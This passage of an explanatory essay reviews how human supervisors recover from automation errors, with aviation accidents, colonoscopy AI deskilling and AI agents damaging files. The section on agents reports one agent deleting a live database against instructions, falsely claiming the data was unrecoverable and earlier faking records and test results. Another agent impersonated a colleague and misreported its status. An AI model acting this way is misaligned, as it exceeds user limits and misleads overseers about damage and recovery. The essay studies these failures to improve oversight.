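- *Going forward* brings the system to a new state that is acceptable, even if nobody planned it. A crew that is too high to land can fly an extra circuit to lose height.
- *Containing the damage* limits or makes up for harm that the supervisor can't undo. An operator closes the valve on a leaking pipe, or a bank refunds a customer.

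Supervisors of physical processes can seldom restore an earlier state completely. An aircraft can return to its previous altitude, but it can't recover the fuel it burned. Software developers can restore earlier states far more often than pilots can, because computers can keep exact copies of them.

Whichever way the supervisor chooses, it has to work before the harm arrives. Measured from the moment of the error, the condition is

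t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(act) < t(harm)

The time to act includes the time the system takes to respond. Suppose the cooling fails in a chemical plant and a vessel will reach its temperature limit in 12 minutes. The operator notices after 4 minutes, then needs 10 to find the cause and 3 to repair it, so the repair is finished at minute 17, 5 minutes too late. But if the operator cuts the heating as soon as they notice the problem, which takes a minute, the vessel may not reach its limit until minute 40. The operator can then find the cause and repair it by minute 18.

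Containment is useful because supervisors can act without first diagnosing the error, and it gives them more time before harm occurs. It requires an action that is safe whatever the cause. Developers usually have one, because stopping a coding agent rarely makes things worse. A driver on a motorway may not, and a pilot can't stop the aircraft in flight to work out what is wrong.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

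In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied why people who have only been watching a process are slower to take it over. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. As the level of automation rose, they went from deciding alone to having the system recommend a choice, act with their consent, act unless they objected, and finally decide and act without them.

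When the expert system failed, participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide without it. They could report the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant for their goal. This loss was smaller among participants who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working through information to passively receiving it. If so, showing supervisors more data will do little to help, because the participants already had the data.

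Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse after the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. An aid that highlights a suspicious reading would therefore be safer than one that recommends shutting down a pump.

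The choice of automation therefore depends partly on how often it fails. If a more automated system saves $20 an hour but makes each failure $50,000 more expensive, it saves money overall only if it fails less than once every 2,500 hours.

The trade-off may be weaker in some workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Professional operators know their plant far better than volunteers know a laboratory task, and they can rely on procedures and colleagues. The pooled result is probably a better guide to a newcomer supervising an unfamiliar system than to an experienced crew.

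### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 260 feet in 2.72 seconds.

Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster with a sound or vibration than with only a visual signal or no signal. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at another task were slower. In most of these studies, drivers received a warning, so they needed almost no time to detect the problem. The Uber operator in Tempe got no useful warning and had to notice the danger herself.

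Average takeover times also hide the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more when their average was longer. Suppose one group of drivers averages 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the times have a long upper tail, as reaction times usually do. About 3% of the group will miss a five-second deadline. If a distraction raises the average by about half, to 4 seconds, and the standard deviation to 2 seconds, about 24% will miss it, eight times as many as before.

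A takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or otherwise intervenes, so it doesn't measure how good the intervention was. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds of warning. Drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally worse. They spent less time looking around and deciding what to do.

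Control can also stay poor for some time after the takeover. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation handed back control. Takeover time doesn't measure this, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane.

### Air France 447

One of the fastest and worst takeovers on record happened on June 1, 2009, aboard an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's aviation safety investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

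The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds and switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. Wings stall when they meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

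| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | One speed display is correct again, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and still climbing |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot applies full thrust while pulling the nose up |
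| 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose for a time, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew needed to do very little about the original fault. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two. BEA concluded from earlier incidents that the flight remained safe as long as crews kept speed, pitch and thrust steady. Doing this would have contained the problem, even without a diagnosis. Instead, the pilot pulled abruptly on the stick, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed. Within the first minute, it had left the range of conditions in which it could keep flying.

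The signals were confusing because the cockpit display listed several consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the faulty speed measurements. The crew noticed that the speeds were wrong but never called for the procedure that dealt with this. The other copilot, presumably trying to help, switched the source of the pilot's speed display just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the wrong reading.

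Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. It had sounded briefly in the first few seconds, and almost all crews who heard it in similar incidents considered it irrelevant. The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. BEA points to the noise of the air, the shaking (which a stall also causes) and a message that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. About 51 seconds after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression of speed, and reduced the thrust to idle. Guidance bars on his display had disappeared and come back, and at times they indicated that he should raise the nose, so he may have been following them.

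The design of the stall warning made the correct response look wrong. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data on the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning.

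The crew had roughly a minute to recover easily and perhaps another to recover with difficulty. Once the captain had been back for about 20 seconds, only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. After more than four minutes, the crew still had not diagnosed the stall. Any account of the pilot's reasons is partly guesswork, because the recorders captured his words and stick movements but not his beliefs.

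Much of the evidence in the accident report concerns skills that the copilots had never had a proper chance to learn, although the accident is often cited as an example of pilots losing their skills to automation. They had practiced stalls at around 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming, but had not practiced flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. A simulator session a few months before the accident had covered faulty airspeeds, but without the stream of messages that appeared that night. Repeating the same exercises more often would therefore have left much of the gap in their training.

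### Do people lose skills to automation?

Bainbridge expected operators' manual skills to fade when automation did the work. To test this directly, researchers need people who did a task well before automation arrived and then had to do it unaided again. Hospitals that introduced AI for colonoscopy provide such a test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the AI marks suspicious areas on the screen.

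*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it. After the introduction, the centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors continued to do examinations both with and without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years in practice and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterward, a relative fall of about a fifth.

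Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, although these were too rare for the study to reveal a small difference.

A comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes that happened at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and shifts in the kinds of patients among the possible explanations. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit is easier to believe. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less far over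 the bowel wall when AI was assisting. Doctors who have got used to waiting for the AI's marker may also search less when the AI is off. Such a habit could harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but it might be much quicker to reverse.

In their letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may practice spotting growths less and focus instead on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish figures show only the fall in detection, with no measured gain elsewhere.

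Budzyń and colleagues replied to the letters by describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for rigorous trials. They also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients. After they start using it, they find them in 30% with AI and 22% without. A trial that compares the last two figures would show a gain of eight percentage points, although detection has risen only two points from the original 28%.

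A later, larger study in Norway (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
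|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did no better or worse than at the start. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill, but the result for the experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five percentage points. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

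Other results suggest that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found that those who had trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who had trained without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

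Based on these studies, a rapid loss of skill is possible but far from established. The studies also test people under easier conditions than supervisors can face when automation fails. A doctor whose AI is off knows it from the start and can search without hurry, while the copilots of Air France 447 had to take over without warning and fly the aircraft in conditions they had never practiced.

### Restoring what an agent has damaged

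A supervisor who keeps copies of the files an AI agent works on can often recover from its errors by restoring an earlier version, even without the skill to do the agent's work by hand. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. (An agent in "YOLO mode" acts without asking.) Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, for example through a command that restores a saved version. It took considerable effort in 29% and was impossible in 40%.

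Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. Many losses were still permanent, which shows that quick detection helps little when the harm is instantaneous. A command that wipes a drive leaves the supervisor no time to diagnose the problem, so recovery depends on a copy made earlier. In 42% of the reports, the harm also reached beyond the agent's project. A developer who backs up only the project's code would have no copy of any files lost outside it.

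Like pilots' incident reports, these leave out most errors that people quickly fix, so 40% is probably much too high for agents' file errors in general.

One way to give supervisors more time to catch an error is to delay its effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, so a mistaken deletion does no harm before then. It also saves intermediate states that the agent can return to. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual while interrupting the user less. The delay doesn't protect users who accept every change without looking.

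An agent's account of the damage it caused is a poor guide to whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent on Replit, an online programming service. According to Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the application's live database despite his instruction to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him the deletion could not be reversed, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it recovered the data.

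If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overlooked an easier way to restore it. He had good reason to doubt the agent because, by his account, it had earlier invented records and produced misleading test results. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that made up recovery steps. In 68% of their cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A supervisor should therefore check the backups directly, preferably after stopping the agent so that it can't damage them too.

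Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company was separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones. This separation limits the damage from similar errors in the future. Rolling back the database would have been a less complete recovery in a busy application, because restoring a database to its state at noon also removes the orders that customers placed at 12:05.

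### When going back repeats the error

Restoring files doesn't help much if the agent then makes the same error again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. In the runs where they measured timing, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before it showed in the outcome was another 67% of the run's length. In a 50-step run, this would put the error at about step 9 and its visible result more than 30 steps later. A supervisor who goes back only a few steps from the visible problem will restore a state that already contains the error.

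Restoring the agent to an early enough point would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In most of the remaining runs, the error had spread to information that several agents shared.

The agents' own attempts at recovery were worse. Agents responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never fully removed it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, then got stuck again in a slightly different way. The counts are approximate because an AI model made these classifications, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks to see whether a restore would have worked. Still, the pattern suggests that a supervisor who only types "try again" may not fix the error.

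To repair forward, the supervisor has to correct the mistaken belief or plan as well as the resulting work. With a coding agent, this can mean rewriting the task description and starting a new session so that the error doesn't carry over from the old conversation. The developer can then discard everything produced after the error or keep it and fix the affected parts.

Whether to discard the work done since an error or repair it depends on how far the error has spread. Suppose an agent has made 41 changes since the error. If the developer discards them, the agent can redo them quickly, but the developer needs 2 minutes to review each new version, or 82 minutes in total. If the developer keeps them, it takes 1 minute to check each change for effects of the error and another 4 minutes to repair each affected change. Keeping the work is quicker if the error affected no more than 10 changes.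 With human colleagues, repair would usually be the better choice because they would take longer to redo the work. Agents make discarding the work more attractive, though the developer's review time still limits the advantage.

### Actions that nobody can recall

Restoring a saved copy can't undo the actions an agent has taken in other people's systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If a supervisor had restored the agent's memory to an earlier point, the account would still have had the wrong name and the wrong colleague would still have had the message.

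Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even add to the harm when payments are involved. Suppose an agent pays a $400 invoice and then makes an unrelated error. If the developer restores the agent to a point before the payment, it has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Conventional software guards against this by attaching the same identifying key to each attempt, which lets the bank recognize a repeat. But an agent writes a new request each time, and Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may not match the new one. The bank would then treat the second payment as separate.

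The supervisor can still compensate for such actions by issuing a refund, sending a correction, or changing a leaked password. Leaks of passwords and other secrets made up 17% of the cases of harm that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, and restoring a backup cannot undo them. Compensation can also be incomplete, since the recipient of a wrong message may have acted on it before the correction arrives.

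The supervisor needs to know what the agent has already done in order to compensate for it. The safest record is one kept outside the agent, such as the bank's list of payments or the mail server's log of sent messages, because restoring the agent doesn't erase it. The supervisor can check that record before letting the agent continue and tell the agent which actions are already complete. The 95 failed runs provide almost no evidence about how well this works, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

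Supervisors would also benefit from knowing beforehand which actions they can undo. In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. They recommend that approval prompts show more clearly whether an action is reversible. A request to edit a file and a request to email every customer may look equally routine, but the developer can undo only the edit.

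## How crews catch errors

Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls and later a third behind them, and none mentioned the stall warning. More people in a cockpit don't guarantee that one will catch what another misses. Airlines had already learned this from accidents in the 1960s and 1970s, and had begun training crews to check and correct one another.

### The Portland accident

The best known of these accidents happened near Portland, Oregon, on December 28, 1978. The crew of United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, lowered the landing gear and felt a thump. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), a corroded joint had separated, and the right gear had dropped fast enough to damage the switch for its indicator light, so the light didn't show that the gear was down. The captain circled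 at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. About an hour later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

The aircraft had started circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for an hour. The crew mentioned several times how much fuel they had, but nobody said how long it would last. The last column of the table gives this time.

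| Time (p.m.) | What the crew said about fuel | Time left at 220 pounds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5:49 | The first officer asks what the gauge shows, and the captain answers 5,000 pounds | 23 minutes |
| 5:50 | The captain plans on another 15 minutes, and the flight engineer warns that this will leave them low | 21 minutes |
| 5:57 | The first officer asks again, and the flight engineer answers 4,000 pounds | 18 minutes |
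| 6:02 | The flight engineer reports about 3,000 pounds | 14 minutes |
| 6:07 | The first officer says they are losing an engine, and the captain asks why | 9 minutes |

Dividing any of these quantities by the rate of use would have shown that the engines would stop between about 6:11 and 6:16. Instead, the captain had the flight engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds of fuel. At the agreed landing time of 6:05, they would have had about 1,500. At 6:01, about five nautical miles from the airport, the first officer accepted a turn away from it and nobody objected. The captain first asked for clearance to approach at 6:07, when the aircraft was 19 nautical miles out and one engine had failed.

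The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who was preoccupied with the landing gear. It also found that the other two crew members either hadn't grasped how serious the fuel state was or hadn't managed to convey their concern to him. The first officer only asked questions about fuel until the first engine failed. The flight engineer gave one clear warning but didn't press it. A captain can easily mistake such restraint for agreement. Nobody seems to have been specifically assigned to watch the fuel. The NTSB recommended assertiveness training for all airline crews.

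### Crew resource management

In other accidents of the period, the NTSB had found captains who expected the rest of the crew to keep quiet unless asked. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the Portland report, NASA research and NTSB recommendations led to a new kind of training, now called crew resource management (CRM). It teaches crews to communicate, cross-check, speak up and share workload.

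Crews can divide the work explicitly. On each flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors the aircraft, its systems and the flying pilot's actions. Airlines used to call the pilot who monitors the "pilot not flying". Dismukes and Berman (2010) explain in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that many airlines have since changed the title to "monitoring pilot" and written at least some of the duties into their manuals. When something breaks, the captain should also decide who deals with the fault and who watches everything else. At Portland, however, all three crew members worked on the landing gear.

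Standard call-outs are short phrases that a pilot must say at fixed points, such as "1,000 feet to go" as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. They draw both pilots' attention to the same event, and if the other pilot misses one, the flying pilot can infer that their attention is elsewhere. Checklists use challenge and response. For example, the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear", and the flying pilot looks at the lights and answers "down, three green". The flying pilot answers with what the lights show because "checked" would be easier to say without looking.

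In closed-loop communication, the listener repeats a message back and the speaker confirms that it is right. When the Portland flight engineer reported 3,000 pounds of fuel, the captain said "Okay" and began discussing what to do if the gear collapsed on landing. His reply did not show whether he had understood.

Graded assertiveness is a way for junior crew members to challenge a captain in steps. They might begin with a question, then state the problem, then propose an action, and finally take control if the danger is immediate and the captain doesn't respond. The Portland first officer stayed on the first step for nearly 20 minutes. At the third step, he might have said that the engines would stop at about 6:12 and they should turn toward the airport now.

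### Whether the training works

Trainers can show fairly easily that CRM training changes how crews behave. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterward, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. In 2008 O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. The small ESSAI trial described earlier is consistent with these findings. However, good behavior in a simulator is weaker evidence than it looks, because crews know someone is assessing their teamwork.

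Accident rates are a poor test of training because accidents are so rare. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights would expect ten accidents in 20 years. If training then halved the risk, the airline would expect five in the next 20. But if the training did nothing, 15 accidents would still split at least that favorably by chance about 15% of the time. Over those 40 years the airline would also have bought safer aircraft and better warning systems, so nobody could credit the training with the whole improvement.

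Supporters of crew resource management (CRM) often cite a United DC-10 that became almost uncontrollable after losing its hydraulic systems over Iowa in July 1989. The crew and an off-duty captain traveling as a passenger worked together to reach Sioux City, and almost 200 people survived the crash landing. One case can't show how often training makes the difference. It is reasonable to believe that CRM helps, since it addresses failures that investigators find repeatedly, but the evidence that it lowers the accident rate is mostly indirect.

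### Threat and error management

Early crew resource management (CRM) training barely covered which problems a crew should expect. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas developed the threat and error management (TEM) model, based partly on watching crews at work. It divides trouble into three stages, and the crew can stop it at each one. The trouble on Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737 that left Cyprus for Prague on August 14, 2005, went through all three.

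A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes an error more likely or reduces safety, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from a controller. On the Helios flight, maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressurization selector on manual. Crews manage threats by expecting them. For example, pilots who know that engineers have worked on an aircraft can check every switch in case it is in the wrong position.

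In this model, an error is something the crew does or fails to do. The Helios pilots should have set the selector to automatic before takeoff. They missed the wrong setting during their preflight preparation and again on two checklists, one before starting the engines and one after takeoff. They could have caught the error on either checklist while it was still harmless.

An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that leaves less margin for safety. The 737 was now in one, climbing without enough pressure in the cabin. The crew's priority at this stage should be to contain the problem, which here meant putting on oxygen masks and descending. But the same horn warns of low cabin pressure and of a wrong setting for takeoff, and the pilots seem to have taken it for the takeoff warning. An equipment-cooling warning distracted them further. They were still discussing both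 warnings with the company at 16,000 feet, and soon afterward they passed out. The autopilot leveled the aircraft at about 34,000 feet and followed the programmed route for three hours, until the fuel ran out. All 121 people aboard died.

In the model, a fault in the automation is a threat because the crew didn't cause it, while a wrong setting entered by a pilot is an error. The distinction matters for training because crews can reduce their own errors by working more carefully but can only prepare for faults in the automation. In both cases, the crew has to notice the state the aircraft is in.

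### Errors on normal flights

Accidents show only the rare flights on which every defense failed, so airlines also study ordinary flights. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots and takes notes. Observers typically find between one and five errors per flight, and crews miss up to half of them. In an audit of 314 flights at three airlines, published in 1999, Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich counted an average of 1.84 errors per flight. Crews caught 36% of the errors. About 85% of all errors had no consequences, while 12% led to an undesired aircraft state, or roughly one such state for every four or five flights.

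Dismukes and Berman's study for NASA used a finer measure. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from written procedure, however small. He and Dismukes found 899, which they called "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible responses to a busy moment.

| Type of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share that someone caught and corrected |
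|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Primary procedures (flying, navigating, setting up systems) | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Of the deviations that were corrected, the pilot who had made the deviation corrected 17%, the other pilot corrected 63%, and air traffic controllers and other people corrected the rest. The other pilot therefore corrected only about 11% of all deviations.

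One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and pilots could get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman therefore estimate that fewer than 1% of opportunities led to a deviation, so the number of deviations doesn't mean that the pilots were careless. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, but 44 of them, or about 1.4 per flight, put the aircraft in an undesired state. Berman also saw crews set up the aircraft's systems wrongly 62 times. Nobody corrected 30 of these errors, which is one for every two flights.

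The low overall catch rate partly reflects how many trivial deviations Berman recorded. In a 2006 simulator study, Thomas and Petrilli found that crews detected and dealt with 63% of errors. The differences within the NASA study are more informative because one observer recorded all the errors in the same way. Pilots corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries on the autopilot control panel, but only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong entry soon makes the aircraft behave unexpectedly, while a skipped verification, like many lapses, usually has no visible effect.

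The study had only one observer, Berman, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same events. He judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, and he noticed more in aircraft he knew well.

### Why checks fail

The most common monitoring deviation was a late or missing "1,000 feet to go" call, which Berman recorded 137 times. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time. An automatic chime sounds at the same point, and many pilots spoke only after hearing it. A call prompted by the chime still directs attention to the altimeter, but it is not an independent check. If someone has programmed the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should, and a pilot who waits for it won't make the call either.

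Checklists failed in more varied ways. At these airlines, a pilot first sets the switches from memory in a fixed order, and then the crew goes through a checklist to confirm the important ones. In 48 cases, pilots merged the two steps and set the switches while reading the list. This saves time, but they check each item only once and never check items that aren't on the list. People find it hard to look carefully at something they checked a minute ago.

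In another 43 cases, pilots responded without properly looking. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who said the doors were closed while looking into his flight bag. The first officer noticed that the aft cargo door was open. Another captain looked at a switch that was off and said it was on. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on thousands of flights can see what they expect to see, or confuse the memory of setting it yesterday with setting it today.

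Monitoring also tends to stop when the crew needs it most. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilized, meaning the aircraft was too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing. Airlines require the crew to abandon such an approach if they haven't fixed it by a certain height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet. Two crews fixed theirs in time and one abandoned the landing. The other eight continued below the limit. All eight became stable before touchdown, but one did so at only 200 feet and landed far down the runway. No monitoring pilot on any flight said exactly what was wrong, for example that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast. Such a call would tell a busy pilot what to correct, and a junior pilot might find it easier to make because they would be stating a fact rather than criticizing.

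Rank still affected who corrected whom. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers caught only 12.1% of the captain's. In earlier simulator studies, captains tended to correct errors with commands and first officers tended to hint, as at Portland. Both most often explained their silence by saying the error was too minor to mention. That is often true, and a pilot who comments on everything will make the cockpit tense, but nobody can be sure at the time which small deviations will matter.

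Familiarity helped, as crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Some individual habits probably helped too. One first officer pointed at each switch as he named it, which slowed him down enough to look and drew the captain's eyes to the switch. Dismukes and Berman worry that CRM training has become a formality at some airlines. Their remedies include practice in challenging a colleague and clearer rules about what to verify, since telling pilots to follow the manual is unlikely to change much.

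### Detecting, pointing out and correcting

From the seat behind the pilots, Berman couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and said nothing. These two failures need different remedies. In *Team Errors* (1999), Kunihide Sasou and James Reason distinguish three ways a team can fail to recover from a member's error: the others may fail to detect it, point it out, or correct it.

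All three steps have to succeed, so the chance of recovery is the product of their probabilities. Suppose a monitoring pilot notices 70% of a colleague's errors and mentions 60% of those, and the crew corrects 90% of the ones mentioned. The crew then recovers from 38% of the errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). Better displays that raised the share noticed to 90% would increase recovery to 49%, while training that instead raised the share mentioned to 90% would increase it to 57%. An airline that measures only the overall recovery rate can't tell which change would help more.

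The Helios crew failed at the first step, since neither pilot detected the wrong setting. A Southwest Airlines crew failed at the second in March 2000, when their aircraft ran off the runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft touched down 44 knots above the target speed, after an approach so steep that it set off automatic warnings (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011, *Collective Failure*). Both pilots knew the approach was outside normal limits, but the first officer didn't mention it because he believed the captain was already correcting it.

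Uncertainty can also keep people quiet. Bell and Kozlowski describe a medical student who saw a member of a surgical team insert a catheter without the usual sterile preparation. She was new to the unit and assumed that children's surgery had different rules. The patient developed an infection three days later. When the student then mentioned the missed preparation on a ward round, one doctor told her she should have said so in the operating room, and another told her the family might overhear. Neither thanked her, so their responses gave her no encouragement to speak up again.

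The Portland crew failed mainly at the third step. The flight engineer noticed that fuel would run low and told the captain, who did nothing about it. A crew can also make the wrong correction. On a China Airlines flight landing at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, the first officer accidentally pressed the button that commands takeoff thrust. The crew's attempts to recover put the aircraft into a steep climb, and it stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

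Speaking up is only useful if colleagues respond well. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* examines these responses in cockpit recordings. On a LOT Polish Airlines flight in 1987, one crew member asked whether there was a fire. The others worked out that an engine was probably burning and ordered it shut down. They responded well to a tentative question, but the fire still destroyed the flight controls and the aircraft crashed.

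Sasou and Reason also distinguish one person's error from an error the whole team shares. A shared error is harder to catch because nobody on the team has a different view to compare it with.

### Control rooms and air traffic control

Investigators of nuclear accidents describe similar problems. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) lists failures that recur in these accidents: operators are slow to challenge a superior, they don't pass on odd readings, and a whole crew commits to a wrong diagnosis while dissenters gradually fall silent. Control-room crews usually have more time than pilots, but this may not help if everyone spends it looking for evidence that fits the same diagnosis. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on team errors in nuclear plants and say that most effort has gone into individual errors, even though investigations show that team errors contribute significantly to accidents.

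In air traffic control, the person checking for errors is often in another building or in the air. A pilot reads back each important instruction by radio, and the controller listens for mistakes. Pilots can also check controllers. On one of the flights Berman observed, a first officer heard a ground controller give another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two nose to nose on the taxiway, and objected immediately. In the NASA study, 25 of the 33 coordination failures between crews and controllers were corrected, a far higher share than for most deviations inside the cockpit. This may be because each side depends on the other's next message and so soon discovers a misunderstanding.

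In *Team Error in Air Traffic Control*, Isaac (2002) found that most of the surrounding conditions that contributed to errors in the incidents she analyzed were difficulties within or between teams. The controllers she surveyed worried most about working with other teams, particularly in emergencies. Each controller separates aircraft alone but depends on others who change with the traffic, so she concluded that "dynamic sets" described these groups better than "team". Unlike two pilots, who can get used to each other over several days, a controller may need help from someone they know only by voice.

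## When a second checker adds little

Two checkers are independent if the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first one missed. If each misses 10% of errors, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third independent checker should cut the misses to 0.1%. This is the basic argument for having a second pilot, a second radiologist or a second reviewer of an AI agent's code, and it works only if the checkers are independent.

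### Putting a number on dependence

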